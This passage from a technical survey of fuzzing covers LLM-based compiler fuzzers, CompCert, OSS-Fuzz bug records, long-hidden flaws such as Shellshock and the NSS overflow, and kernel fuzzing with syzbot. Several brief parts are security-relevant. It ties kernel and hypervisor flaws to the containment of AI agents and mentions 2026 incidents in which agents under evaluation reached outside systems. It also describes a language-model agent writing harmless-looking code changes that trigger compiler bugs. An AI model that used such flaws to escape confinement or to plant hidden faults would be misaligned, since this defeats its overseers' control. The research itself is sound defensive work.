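The totals don't rank the methods, because the tools ran for different lengths of time and on different versions.

### Generators that use language models

*Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (Ni and Li, 2025) describes why early attempts to have language models write the test programs did poorly. One such tool, Fuzz4All, produced about 16,000 valid C programs in 24 hours, averaging 18 lines each, and only 37% of its output was valid. Csmith generates around a million programs overnight, 99.96% of them valid. Fuzz4All found crashes in C compilers but no miscompilations.

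Ni and Li's own tool, LegoFuzz, uses the language model only before it starts generating programs, to rewrite functions from 146 open-source projects into a simple standard form. LegoFuzz runs each function on random inputs, records the results and discards invalid functions, leaving more than half a million. It then combines these into programs of up to tens of thousands of lines. For example, if it has recorded that the function b returns 10 when given 5, it can replace a 10 in another function with a call to b(5). The program still behaves the same, but the compiler now has to analyse the two functions together. The tool found 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 30 of them miscompilations, and developers had fixed 56 by the time of publication.

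Other recent tools also put most of the knowledge into the preparation. *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (2025) takes its alterations from old bug reports and led to 65 new reports for GCC and LLVM. *Bootstrapping Fuzzers for Compilers of Low-Resource Language Dialects Using Language Models* (2025) reports 88 bugs in compilers built on the MLIR framework, where earlier fuzzers found 16, and none in two of the projects. In such cases part of the success is due to the language model, which supplied the material for the blind part of the search.

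Traditional differential testing still finds bugs in younger compilers. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) describes SolSmith, which tests the main compiler for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. SolSmith found 25 miscompilations. Eight were in production code, and the testers caught the others before release.

### CompCert, a compiler with a proof

CompCert is a C compiler that has a machine-checked proof that the code it generates matches the source code. The proof doesn't cover every step from source file to running program. When Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, part of the front end, which translates C source into the compiler's internal form, was unverified. The proof also relied on hand-written models of C and of each processor, and an ordinary assembler did the final conversion into machine code.

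The team spent about six CPU-years running Csmith against it. By comparison, the experiment with a million programs and 21 compiler versions took 20 four-core machines a week and a half, or about 2.3 years of time on a single core. They found three groups of errors:

- Six bugs in the unverified front end produced wrong code without warning. One affected a function that tests whether −1 is at most the result of a logical "and". That result is always 0 or 1, so the answer should be yes, but CompCert's code for PowerPC processors returned no. The comparison should have treated −1 as a signed number.
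- Two bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction that reserved 44,432 bytes of memory, but the field for that number has only 16 bits and can't hold it. The model omitted the limit because the developers assumed that the assembler would reject such an instruction, and it did.
- A handful of other bugs crashed the compiler.

Csmith found no optimization errors in CompCert, though it had found them in every other compiler tested. Partly in response to the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended its correctness proof to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

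Marcozzi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that intensive fuzzing with Csmith and EMI had still found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), Monniaux and Boulmé point to places where an error could still lead to wrong code, such as the models of the source and target languages and some of the ways CompCert calls outside algorithms while it runs. Developers who extend CompCert still use tests alongside proofs, as *Testing a Formally Verified Compiler* (2023) reports.

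When a fuzzer finds nothing, it is usually unclear whether the program is sound or the fuzzer is weak. CompCert's proof is a separate reason to believe that its verified parts are sound, and the same generator had found wrong-code bugs in ten other compilers. The result is therefore good evidence that the prevalence claim has exceptions, and that the remaining flaws tend to be in whatever the proof assumes or leaves out. But Csmith's programs at the time had no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, and Regehr, one of Csmith's makers, notes on his blog that CompCert doesn't accept all the C that Csmith generates by default. Verification also limits the compiler. Marcozzi and colleagues point out that CompCert does not support C++ and that its optimizations are less mature than those of GCC or LLVM.

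### Do these bugs affect real software?

Csmith's programs look nothing like code a person would write, so critics have argued that the bugs it finds rarely matter and that users would soon report any that did. Yang and colleagues answered that application developers had independently run into at least eight of the wrong-code bugs the team had reported, which shows that some of the bugs matter but not how many.

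Marcozzi and colleagues tested the objection. They took 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had fixed. Four families of fuzzers had found 27 of them, users compiling their own code had found ten, and Alive, a tool that checks optimizations by proof, had found the other eight. For each bug they built a compiler with the fault, one without it, and a third that printed a warning whenever the fault would have had an effect. They then compiled 309 Debian Linux packages, totaling over 10 million lines of code, and compared the resulting binaries (files of machine code). If the binaries differed, they ran the package's own tests on both.

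| Found by | Bugs | Builds | Faulty code reached | Fault possibly triggered | Binary changed | Test failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 27 | 8,284 | 70% | 28% | 6% | 1 |
| Users | 10 | 3,070 | 65% | 19% | 2% | 1 |
| Alive | 8 | 2,472 | 43% | 13% | 7% | 0 |

The bugs found by fuzzers changed 477 binaries, and two of the 27 bugs account for 329 of those. The one test failure was in zsh, a command interpreter. A statement inside a loop should have run only after an error, but the compiler moved it out of the loop, so zsh reported an error in a valid command.

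Tests can miss a lot. Among 39 packages where the researchers could measure coverage, the median test suite executed 47% of the code, and about 13% of the test runs failed to work at all. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on the database SQLite, whose tests execute over 98% of its code. They found one failure, which came from miscompiled code in the tests themselves. They also examined some of the changed binaries by hand and concluded that most differences were harmless or would matter only in very unusual circumstances.

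The critics were right that bugs found by fuzzers seldom affect ordinary software, but apparently wrong that bugs found by users matter more. Marcozzi and colleagues suggest that developers of a mature compiler have already fixed every bug that common code triggers, and that the rest are corner cases however people find them. However, a bug reported by a user has by definition affected at least one real program, and the study measured only its effect on other programs.

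Derek Jones, one of the critics, replied in Shape of Code's *How useful are automatically generated compiler tests?* (2020). He had expected the bugs from fuzzers to be triggered less often than those from users. Instead, the ten from Csmith were possibly triggered in 1,043 builds and the ten from EMI in 948, compared with 593 for the ten from users. At first he wrote that he seemed to be wrong. The next day he added a statistical test that shuffled the bugs between the groups at random. The total for the users' bugs was 593 or lower in 18% of the shuffles with Csmith's bugs and in 12% of those with EMI's, so the difference could easily be chance. The correction is fair, since ten bugs in each group are too few to show which kind matters more, but the study can still show that neither kind had much effect on these packages.

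A second reply is that an attacker need not wait for ordinary code to trigger a bug. Marcozzi and colleagues cite a 2015 demonstration in which Bauer and others used an LLVM bug that Orange had found to hide a backdoor in a program. The bug was also in Marcozzi's sample, where it changed none of the 307 packages that compiled.

*Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) measured both situations in zero-knowledge virtual machines, which produce a proof that a compiled program ran correctly. (Donaldson also worked on the 2019 study.) The proof covers the compiled program, so after a miscompilation the system can validly prove a result that the source code would never give. The researchers collected 88 known bugs in LLVM and the Rust compiler, and 48 of them produced wrong output on SP1, a popular system, in programs written to trigger them.

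Existing programs were again almost unaffected. In 447 of 552 pairs of a program and a bug, the faulty and the repaired compiler produced identical files, and in the others the researchers found no difference in behaviour. They then asked a language-model agent to write small changes to 20 projects. The changes had to look like ordinary improvements, leave the meaning of the source code unchanged and trigger a known bug. The agent succeeded in 11 projects, at a median cost of about $40 per project. In one, a photo editor, a request to darken an image by the maximum amount left it unchanged, and SP1 would have proved that result correct.

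The agent tried 366 project-bug pairs and succeeded in 12. In four of these the program gave wrong output, and in the other eight it failed on valid input. Tan and colleagues took their bugs from public bug trackers, so the results apply to miscompilations in general rather than to those found by fuzzers. The agent's search was also not blind, because it had each bug's description and looked for code that could trigger it.

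## Continuous fuzzing of open-source software and the old vulnerabilities it found

Csmith and its successors tested a handful of compilers for a few years. OSS-Fuzz, a free service from Google, has fuzzed a growing list of open-source projects since December 2016, and most of its bug reports eventually become public. These reports are probably the largest record of what blind search finds in software that people depend on.

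### How the service works

A project's developers write the harnesses and build instructions. The rest is mostly automatic, as Ding and Le Goues describe in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021). Google's machines keep rebuilding the software and run the harnesses under several fuzzers, including libFuzzer and AFL, with sanitizers on. When a run fails, the service checks whether it has already reported the same bug, shrinks the input, and tries it on older versions to find the change that introduced the bug. The developers then get a private report, which becomes public after 90 days, or 30 days after a fix if that is sooner.

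Five months after its launch, OSS-Fuzz was trying 10 trillion inputs a day on 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities (Google, *OSS-Fuzz*, 2017). By November 2018 it had found over 9,000 bugs (Google, 2018). The latest specific totals, from May 2025, are over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects (Google, *OSS-Fuzz* project page). In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) report that an AI agent now drafts patches for some of the bugs. They argue that fuzzing is still needed because AI agents that scan code raise many false alarms and cost too much for most projects to run continuously.

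Ten trillion inputs a day over 47 projects is about 210 billion per project. If each input were an independent try, a flaw that one input in a trillion triggers would have a 19% chance of appearing in a day and a 99.8% chance in a month. A flaw that remains undetected after years of such testing may be triggered by extremely few of the inputs that the harness produces, or the harness may be unable to reach it, or the sanitizers may not recognize it as a failure.

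### The bugs of the first four years

Ding and Le Goues collected 23,907 public reports on 316 projects, dated between May 2016 and October 2020. They sorted the most common kinds of bug by the harm each could do.

| Kind of bug | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Program crashes, hangs or runs out of memory | 12,316 | 52% |
| Faulty logic, such as an integer overflow or a failed internal check | 5,613 | 23% |
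| Reads memory it shouldn't, as in Heartbleed | 3,232 | 14% |
| Writes past the end of a block of memory | 438 | 2% |
| Other | 2,308 | 10% |

Most of the bugs could therefore stop a program but would not by themselves let an attacker steal data or take control. The rarest kind is the most dangerous, because an attacker who can write to the wrong memory may be able to run their own code. These shares depend on what the sanitizers can detect as well as on the software. Sanitizers can't detect that a user opened a file without permission, for example, so the records contain no bugs of that kind. The security company Palo Alto Networks claims that only 8% of the 14,090 vulnerabilities its AI system found in open-source code are of kinds that fuzzers are suited to finding, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). The company has not named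 any of the affected projects.

Only 98 of the bugs had an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and 80 of those entries were for dangerous reads or writes of memory. The number of entries is a poor measure of how many bugs were dangerous. Google had counted 264 potential vulnerabilities in the first five months alone, and Ding and Le Goues suggest that many developers don't know how the catalogue works or don't want to apply for an entry.

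About 13% of the bugs were flaky, meaning that the same input did not reliably reproduce the failure. So Godefroid's statement that every fuzzing report comes with an input that reproduces the failure is not quite true at this scale. Many of the flaky bugs were timeouts or memory shortages, and a busy machine, rather than the program, may have caused some of them. Developers left 86% of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. The reports become public even if the bugs are not fixed, so an attacker can read them and try the attached inputs.

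Some bugs also hinder the search. If most inputs crash a program at its first step, the fuzzer can hardly test the later steps. The service marked 11% of the bugs it checked for this problem as "fuzz blockers". It typically found them within a day, but developers took a median of 12 days to fix them, compared with 4 days for other bugs. In many projects, discoveries came in bursts separated by long quiet periods. Removing a blocker or adding a harness could plausibly start such a burst.

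Bugs took a median of 5 days to find, counted from the change that introduced them, and another 5.3 days to fix. Earlier research had found that vulnerabilities in general survived for a median of 438 days, and buffer overflows for 781. The 5 days include only bugs that the service found, so the comparison doesn't show that continuous fuzzing shortens a flaw's life from years to days. A flaw that the service has missed since 2016 is left out of the median until someone finds it. For bugs older than a project's enrolment, the days are presumably counted from the first version that the service built, so even a bug from the 1990s can be recorded as a few days old.

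Ding and Le Goues's figures don't fit their claim that the times to detection follow an exponential distribution, which is what we would expect if every bug had the same chance of turning up each day. With a median of 5 days, only about 1% of bugs should take longer than 32 days. But the median for reproducible timeouts was 32 days, and the slower half of those alone makes up about 6% of all the bugs. This long tail better fits Böhme and Falk's picture, in which some flaws are far rarer than others.

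### Bugs found at enrolment and after changes

Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions on 878 projects, each with at least a year of records. A session here is the fuzzing that follows one build of the software, usually once a day. (They describe a session as lasting about ten minutes. That would add up to fewer than 500 hours per project in eight years, while Google speaks of hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing, so it is safer to think of a session as a day's work of unknown size.)

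The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects. The share fell to 20% in the second session and below 5% in the 26th, then stayed around a median of 2.19%. At that rate, a project with daily sessions would find bugs in about eight of them a year. The real rates are probably somewhat higher, because Shirai and colleagues counted only bugs that developers later fixed.

Most of the bugs found in the first sessions must have existed before the projects enrolled. They are good evidence for the prevalence claim, because most of the projects were widely used and their developers cared enough about security to sign up. The early burst of discoveries also supports Böhme and Falk's advice to fuzz everything for a short time, since a few sessions find many of the easily triggered bugs.

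The steady rate afterwards is consistent with their law, under which new discoveries in an unchanged program become ever rarer, because these programs keep changing. According to *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025), Zhu and Böhme's 2021 study of the same service found that each project keeps producing bugs at a constant rate after an initial burst, and that about 77% of the new ones come from recent changes to the code. After the burst, then, the fuzzers mostly find newly introduced bugs rather than old ones.

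Shirai and colleagues found indirect support for this when they compared coverage before and after each session.

| Coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| Stayed the same | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Fell | 27.9% | 18.4% |

Unsurprisingly, fuzzers find bugs when they reach new code. But they also find bugs more often than usual when coverage falls. Shirai and colleagues think this is because developers have just made a large change that the stored inputs don't yet exercise. Coverage can also fall slowly without any bug, as it did in mbedtls, an encryption library, where the fuzzers kept executing about the same number of lines for years while the library grew.

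Many of Google's 50,000 bugs were in code that was a few days old and had perhaps never reached a user, so the total is not a count of flaws that had survived long use. It is evidence of how often programmers make mistakes that a fuzzer can catch, which is relevant to the prevalence claim, but it is weaker evidence of how many mistakes remain in code that people have reviewed and used for years.

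None of these records shows how many flaws remain. As in the tests of CompCert, a lack of new reports may mean that the code is sound or only that the fuzzing is weak.

The famous cases of long-hidden flaws are a selected sample. People write about flaws that are old, simple or dangerous and that occur in well-known software. They rarely write about a fuzzer that ran on an old parser for a month and found nothing. The cases below can therefore show that flaws survive for many years in important software, and sometimes why, but not how often this happens.

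### The bash bugs after Shellshock

Bash is the usual command interpreter on Linux. Since 1989 it has let one bash process pass a function to another as text in an environment variable, a named piece of text that a program gives to the programs it starts. In September 2014 the Unix specialist Stéphane Chazelas reported that bash also ran any commands that came after the function. Some web servers copied parts of a visitor's request into environment variables before starting bash, so strangers could run commands on those servers. The flaw, known as Shellshock, had been in bash for about 25 years.

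Bash's maintainer released a patch on September 24 that stopped bash from running the extra commands. But bash still passed text from strangers to its full parser, which nobody had designed for hostile input. Zalewski (2014), in *the other bash RCEs (CVE-2014-6277 and CVE-2014-6278)*, called the patch "conclusively" broken on October 1 and announced two more flaws, either of which could let a stranger run commands on a machine that had only that patch. He had found them with AFL, in a week when many other security researchers were studying the same few functions.

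AFL supplies its inputs as files, so the tester makes a small change to bash that copies each input into an environment variable. One short line that defines a function is enough as a seed. Published instructions for repeating the search recommend running bash in an empty directory, with a seed that contains a command to create a file. If a new file appears in the directory, bash has executed text that it should only have stored. The tester can use this as a second oracle to catch flaws that let a stranger run commands without causing a crash.

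By then AFL had been available for most of a year and presumably could have found these flaws at any time. But as with Heartbleed, someone first had to know that this part of the program could receive text from strangers. Florian Weimer of Red Hat had also written a different patch that didn't depend on finding each flaw. It makes bash parse only variables whose names carry a special marking that a website visitor can't add. Machines with this patch were almost certainly safe from both new flaws before anyone published them, and from any others still in the parser.

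### A missing size check in NSS

When NSS, Mozilla's encryption library, checks a digital signature, it copies the signature into a 2,048-byte block of memory, which is enough for the largest key its developers expected anyone to use. In 2021, Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, discovered that NSS never checked whether the signature would fit. A longer one overwrote the neighbouring memory, including the addresses of functions that NSS was about to call. Because NSS copies the signature before checking whether it is genuine, a few kilobytes of the letter A would be enough to cause the overflow (Ormandy, 2021).

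The faulty code dated from October 2003 and became exploitable when developers reorganized it in June 2012. In 2017 developers repeated the mistake when they added support for another type of signature. Mozilla (2021) rated the flaw, CVE-2021-43527, as critical. It probably affected the email program Thunderbird and the office suite LibreOffice, among others, but it did not affect the Firefox browser.

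For most old flaws, we can only guess how carefully anyone had looked at the code. Ormandy lists who had tested this library:

- Mozilla's own security team fuzzed it with libFuzzer and ran a large test suite, with nightly builds that included AddressSanitizer.
- NSS was one of the first projects in OSS-Fuzz.
- Coverity, a tool that analyses source code without running it, had monitored NSS since at least 2008.
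- Google's Chrome browser used NSS until 2015, and the Chrome team had its own tests and fuzzers for it.

This kind of flaw is not hard to find either. AddressSanitizer detects such overflows easily, no checksum blocked the fuzzer, and the stored inputs already included relevant certificates. Ormandy gives three reasons why everyone missed it.

First, Mozilla fuzzed each component separately. One harness gave random data to the part of NSS that decodes certificates, then threw away the result. It may have produced oversized keys many times, but it never used one to check a signature. Second, the harnesses limited each input to 10,000 bytes, although NSS accepts much larger ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the key and signature in Ormandy's own example total only about 4,200 bytes. Third, OSS-Fuzz reported coverage for the whole project. Other harnesses, which tested network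 connections with a fixed certificate, had executed the vulnerable code many times, so the report listed it as well tested, even though none of those harnesses could have changed the size of the signature.

The probability of triggering the flaw, p in the earlier calculations, was zero or close to it for each existing harness. More machines would not have helped with the first and third problems. A single harness that decoded a certificate and then verified it would probably have raised p enough for an ordinary fuzzer to find the flaw.

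Ormandy found the flaw with an experimental fuzzer that recorded which code each input executed and the chain of function calls that led to it. Recording the calls can help when, for example, a program has one command that clears as much memory as the user asks for, and a second that calls the first with a fixed, safe amount. The second command executes all the code of the first, so a fuzzer that records only coverage may discard an input with the first command as redundant if it has already tried the second, even though only the first lets an attacker choose a dangerous amount. Ormandy's fuzzer would keep both inputs. It could also split certificates into fields and recombine them, so its design included some information about the format, but none about what a signature is for.

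He doesn't credit his own ideas for the discovery, and writes that he sees no reason why "even rudimentary fuzzing techniques" could not have found the flaw earlier. The case complicates both sides of the argument about blind search, because blind search found a serious flaw that expert reviewers had overlooked for years, but only after several other blind searches, run by capable people with plenty of computers, had missed it.

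### An OpenSSL flaw behind a missing harness

Since 2023 Google has used language models to write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz. The model drafts a harness, corrects it until it compiles, runs it, fixes obvious mistakes, then runs the fuzzer for longer and sorts the crashes. The system gives the model information about the project, such as function definitions and examples of how existing tests call those functions, so that it invents fewer details.

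According to Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), these harnesses reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The fuzzers found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already undergone hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. SC Media reports that a Google model called code-bison wrote the harnesses in all 26 cases, and that most of the flaws were reads outside the permitted memory.

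The best known of them, CVE-2024-9143, was in OpenSSL. Few libraries have probably received more attention since Heartbleed, and according to GitHub, OSS-Fuzz has 139 separate fuzzers for it. Google believes the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that no existing harness could have found it. The flaw was in functions for elliptic-curve encryption that let the calling program describe its own curve with a list of numbers. For certain invalid descriptions, OpenSSL read or wrote outside the memory it had set aside.

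OpenSSL (2024) gave the flaw its lowest rating, "Low", and did not issue a new release to fix it. All the protocols its developers knew of either use a fixed list of curves or encode the curve's description in a form that can't express the dangerous values. An attacker could exploit the flaw only in a program that accepted curves in some unusual format. The developers could not rule out that the attacker could then run their own code, but they thought it unlikely that any vulnerable program existed. The flaw was old and in one of the most closely examined libraries in the world, but it may have lasted partly because hardly anyone had a reason to use those functions in that way.

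Google calls this vulnerability one of the first in critical software that language models discovered. More exactly, a model wrote the harness and a blind fuzzer found the flaw. Before that harness existed, fuzzers could not reach the flaw however many inputs they tried. In another project, cJSON, a model's harness exposed a new vulnerability in a function for which a person had already written a harness. A different harness can call a function with other settings or in another order, so the fuzzer searches a different set of inputs.

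Existing harnesses can also contain errors. By its own count, a team called FuzzingBrain checked 586 harnesses from OSS-Fuzz and proposed 53 corrections, 45 of which it lists as verified or merged. The team reports in *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* that this work exposed a 25-year-old out-of-bounds memory read in OpenSSL's code for DES, an old encryption method. OpenSSL evidently had other flaws too, since an AI system found all twelve that OpenSSL's developers announced in January 2026, according to the finders' account in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026).

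### Flaws that survived years of enrolment

Many Linux desktops use GStreamer to play audio and video. On Ubuntu, opening a folder of videos can start it, because it generates the preview images. In December 2024 a researcher at GitHub reported 29 new vulnerabilities in it, several of them high-risk. OSS-Fuzz had by then been fuzzing the project for seven years.

The service's public statistics mostly explain this. GStreamer's two active fuzzers together ran about 19% of its code, compared with 93% for the compression library bzip2. The researcher aims for more than 90% coverage before he tries anything more refined. He blames some of the neglect on enrolment itself, because developers who aren't security experts may feel that Google now protects their project and stop paying attention, even if the project no longer builds and the fuzzers aren't running.

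GitHub's other examples are less extreme. Poppler, which displays PDF files, had 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage. But Ubuntu's document viewer, which is built on Poppler, also opens files in an older format called DjVu, using a separate library that was not part of the OSS-Fuzz build. That library had a critical flaw that let an attacker take over a victim's machine once the victim opened a malicious file. Exiv2, which reads and writes the descriptive data in photographs, joined OSS-Fuzz in 2021, and the fuzzing uncovered several vulnerabilities. Other researchers later found more in the code that writes files. Testers tend to concentrate on the code that reads them because it is the obvious target for a malicious file.

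The flaw in libwebp, Google's library for WebP images, is harder to explain by neglect, because OSS-Fuzz was already testing the library before the flaw was reported. Apple's security team and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported it in September 2023 as CVE-2023-4863, when attackers were already using it. To decompress an image, libwebp builds several lookup tables from codes in the file. It reserved enough memory for the largest tables that valid codes can produce, but it filled in each table before checking that the code was valid. To cause an overflow, an image needed several valid tables close to the maximum size, followed by an invalid one that was too large. A person who understood the arithmetic could construct such an image deliberately, but random changes would very rarely produce one. Coverage feedback would give little help, because libwebp builds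 large tables with the same code as small ones. The fuzzers could reach the faulty code, but inputs that caused the overflow were probably too rare for them to find.

Someone can also weaken a project's fuzzing on purpose. In July 2023, the contributor who later put a backdoor into the compression library XZ Utils got OSS-Fuzz to disable a feature called ifunc in its builds of the library, and the backdoor later used that feature. Ordinary fuzzing would probably have missed the backdoor anyway. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) explains that such fuzzing looks for crashes and memory errors, which a backdoor need not cause.

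Their own tool, Lily, gives a fuzzer a different oracle. It records which kinds of request a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. Lily reports the latest change as suspicious if an input leads to a combination of requests that is unusual for the program and that the previous version doesn't produce on the same input. One of the backdoors that motivated the work was in the file server vsFTPd and gave full control of the machine to anyone who entered ":)" as a username. An ordinary fuzzer could send that username and count the run as a pass.

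In ten-minute runs, Lily detected an average of 90% of the backdoors in 13 altered versions of real projects, and it raised false alarms on 0.2% of harmless changes. Some of the backdoors were artificial, and the tool's makers ran the trial. They say Lily would probably have stopped the vsFTPd backdoor and two others, but they don't include XZ Utils among them.

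## Fuzzing kernels and hypervisors

An attacker who takes over a library such as libwebp controls only the program that uses it, and the operating system still limits what that program can do. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, enforces those limits. It gives each program its own memory and controls which files, network connections and devices the program may use. To open a file or send data, a program must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. Linux has several hundred kinds of system call.

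A hypervisor does a similar job for whole operating systems. It runs several virtual machines, called guests, on one physical computer and gives each one simulated hardware. Cloud companies can therefore rent parts of one machine to customers who don't trust each other. Containers separate programs with less overhead, but they share the host machine's kernel.

Restrictions higher up depend on the kernel and hypervisor. A file permission, for example, is a record that the kernel checks before it opens the file. If a flaw lets a program overwrite the kernel's memory, the program may be able to bypass file permissions, network rules and container limits at once, however carefully they were set up. Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues (2021) warn in *Nyx* that exploiting a single hypervisor fault can give a customer full access to every other virtual machine on the same host. That is the worst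 case, and many faults do much less.

Developers commonly rely on kernels and hypervisors to confine AI agents, since agents that write and run code usually do so in a container or a virtual machine. The record of flaws in these layers is therefore direct evidence about one kind of AI safeguard. It provides little evidence about mistakes in configuring the boundary, which contributed to some of the 2026 incidents where agents under evaluation reached outside systems.

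### syzkaller and its descriptions of system calls

Random bytes are a poor input for a kernel. To write to a file, a program first calls "open", which returns a number, and then passes that number to "write". If a fuzzer picked this 32-bit number at random, the kernel would almost always reject the call at its first check.

syzkaller, the main fuzzer for Linux, therefore uses handwritten descriptions of the system calls. According to Zou, Li and colleagues, in *SyzScope*, these encode the values that each argument can take and the relationships between calls. With them, syzkaller works much like AFL, except that its inputs are sequences of calls, in which a later call can use the result of an earlier one. It makes new sequences by adding, removing or altering calls, and runs each one in a virtual machine on a kernel compiled to record coverage. If the kernel reports an error, syzkaller saves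 the log and tries to find a short sequence that reproduces the failure.

The oracle is a set of kernel sanitizers, including a version of AddressSanitizer. Others detect the use of uninitialized memory, or two parts of the kernel accessing the same data at the same time. syzkaller also detects warnings from checks that kernel developers put in their code.

A kernel has one advantage over a library as a target. Nobody can blame a crash on a harness that misused the code, because a kernel has to withstand any sequence of calls from an untrusted program. (Some calls require administrator rights, and those are a matter of dispute.)

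Syzkaller's descriptions cover the kernel's interface but not what anyone uses a call for, so the search is still blind. Missing descriptions limit what it can test, as the missing harness did for OpenSSL. In *syzbot dashboard*, Vyukov (2018) told kernel developers that if syzkaller found no bugs in their part of the kernel, it most likely wasn't testing that part and needed more descriptions.

Google's syzbot service has run syzkaller continuously on new versions of Linux since 2017. It automatically sends its reports to the kernel's mailing lists, as syzkaller's documentation explains, and merges similar crashes into the report already open. One report from syzbot (2026), dated July 15, concerns a read of freed memory in the networking code of a pre-release version of Linux 7.2. It lists the exact source version, compiler and kernel settings, but syzbot had not yet found a way to reproduce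 the failure, so developers had only a log to work from.

### The backlog of reports

Syzbot's *intel-wired-lan subsystem* page also gives totals for all of upstream Linux, the main version from which others derive. Two earlier pages, for the *rust subsystem* and the *acpi subsystem*, give these totals for October 2025 and January 2026.

| | Open | Fixed | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,507 | 6,659 | 17,041 |
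| January 2026 | 1,452 | 6,881 | 17,872 |
| Later in 2026 | 1,563 | 7,620 | 19,929 |

Developers fixed 961 more bugs over this period, while the number of open reports rose by only 56. The backlog is large but fairly stable, partly because syzbot and its users closed another 2,888 reports as invalid, three times as many as developers fixed.

Slow repairs explain little of the backlog of open syzbot bugs. According to Zou and colleagues, in June 2021 syzbot reported a new bug at least every 0.4 days, and developers took an average of 51 days to fix one. If they had fixed every bug at that speed, about 130 (51/0.4) would have been open at any time, but 888 were open a year later. The average includes only bugs that developers fixed, so probably nobody was working on most of the open ones.

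Biggers (2022), in *Auto-invalidating old syzbot reports?*, noted that 577 of those 888 reports were more than a year old. He wrote that many were for bugs that had already been fixed, and that others had been forgotten or sent to the wrong person. Aleksandr Nogikh replied that syzbot automatically closes old reports only if they have no reproducer. A developer quoted in *Why is this Syzbot issue still marked as open* complained that a bug could stay open for almost three months after its fix, until the fix had reached every kernel version that syzbot tests.

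The count of open reports therefore overstates how many bugs remain. The count of invalid reports may include real bugs that syzbot triggered once and could not trigger again, since age and a lack of evidence are enough to close a report.

Some kernel developers also think that most of the reports don't matter. Tso (2026), in *Re: Policy regarding linux-next only changes*, writes that the vast majority of the reports he sees require administrator rights or a maliciously corrupted disk image that someone has mounted without checking. He would welcome patches if somebody paid for the work, but neither he nor the people who control his budget consider such attacks a priority. Handa (2026), who had been sending in fixes for bugs that syzbot found, replied that a minor bug in one part of the kernel can keep syzbot from finding a critical one in another. OSS-Fuzz has the same problem with "fuzz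 blockers".

Tso's reasoning is sound for an ordinary server, where an administrator can already do anything to the machine and gains little from a bug that crashes it. It is weaker where the administrator is confined. Some systems give untrusted code administrator rights inside a container but not outside it, and a bug that only an administrator can trigger could still matter on those systems.

### Bugs that looked harmless

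syzbot names each bug after the first error it detects and stops the run there. That is sensible for finding bugs, because the kernel is already in a corrupted state and later errors say little about the cause. But the first error may also be the least dangerous one. If the kernel reads from a block of memory that it has already released, it may go on to write there a few lines later.

Zou, Li and colleagues built SyzScope to look for such consequences. They call a bug high-risk if it can make the kernel write to the wrong memory, release memory it shouldn't, or run code at an address taken from corrupted memory. They call everything else low-risk, including reads of the wrong memory and failed internal checks. They searched for high-risk effects in 1,170 bugs that looked low-risk in syzbot's reports.

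For bugs that developers had already fixed, the researchers first fuzzed around the original input for up to three hours, on a kernel altered to continue after an error. They used the fix to check that any new failure had the same cause. Open bugs had no fix to check against, so the researchers went straight to the next step, which was to search the source code for dangerous operations that the bug might affect. A constraint solver then worked out whether the program could reach those operations, as in white-box fuzzing.

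| First error reported | Bugs | Found to be high-risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read of wrong or released memory | 287 | 137 | 48% |
| Invalid pointer or serious failed check | 298 | 21 | 7% |
| Warning or similar message | 585 | 25 | 4% |
| Total | 1,170 | 183 | 16% |

About half of the bugs that first appeared as bad reads turned out to be more serious. Of the 183 high-risk bugs, 173 allowed some kind of bad write. Among the fixed bugs, fuzzing alone revealed 66 of the high-risk ones and the other two steps revealed 65 more, so only the first 66 are clearly a success for blind search.

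The labels matter because developers use them to decide what to fix first. They took an average of 29 days to deal with writes outside a block of memory and 89 days to deal with reads outside one. Syzbot reported a bug, CVE-2019-2215, that could give an attacker control of most Android phones. Developers fixed it in upstream Linux within 52 days, but the fix took more than a year to reach the Android kernels because nobody had recognized the bug as a security problem. Google recognized it as one only after attackers were caught using it.

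Zou, Li and colleagues don't claim that all 183 high-risk bugs are exploitable, and a later study by some of the same researchers, *SyzBridge* (Zou, Hao and colleagues, 2024), suggests that few are in practice. *SyzBridge* compares the 183 bugs with about five known real-world exploits of bugs that syzbot had found. Those exploits worked against distributions, the versions of Linux that people install, such as Ubuntu and Fedora. Zou, Hao and colleagues see this as contradicting the tools that rate hundreds of syzbot's bugs as high-risk. Five is a minimum, because attackers have good reason to keep exploits secret. Still, SyzScope's tests were on upstream Linux, and a distribution may use different settings or leave out the faulty part altogether. The 16% is best read as the share of seemingly minor bugs that can corrupt memory dangerously, which is larger than the share an attacker could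 use.

### How a guest talks to its hypervisor

syzbot also tests KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. In a monthly report from July 2026, syzbot (2026) lists 68 fixed issues and seven open ones, with no new issues in 31 days. This may partly reflect how syzkaller works. It mostly makes system calls, which is how programs on the host control KVM, while an attacker in a virtual machine would approach KVM from the other side.

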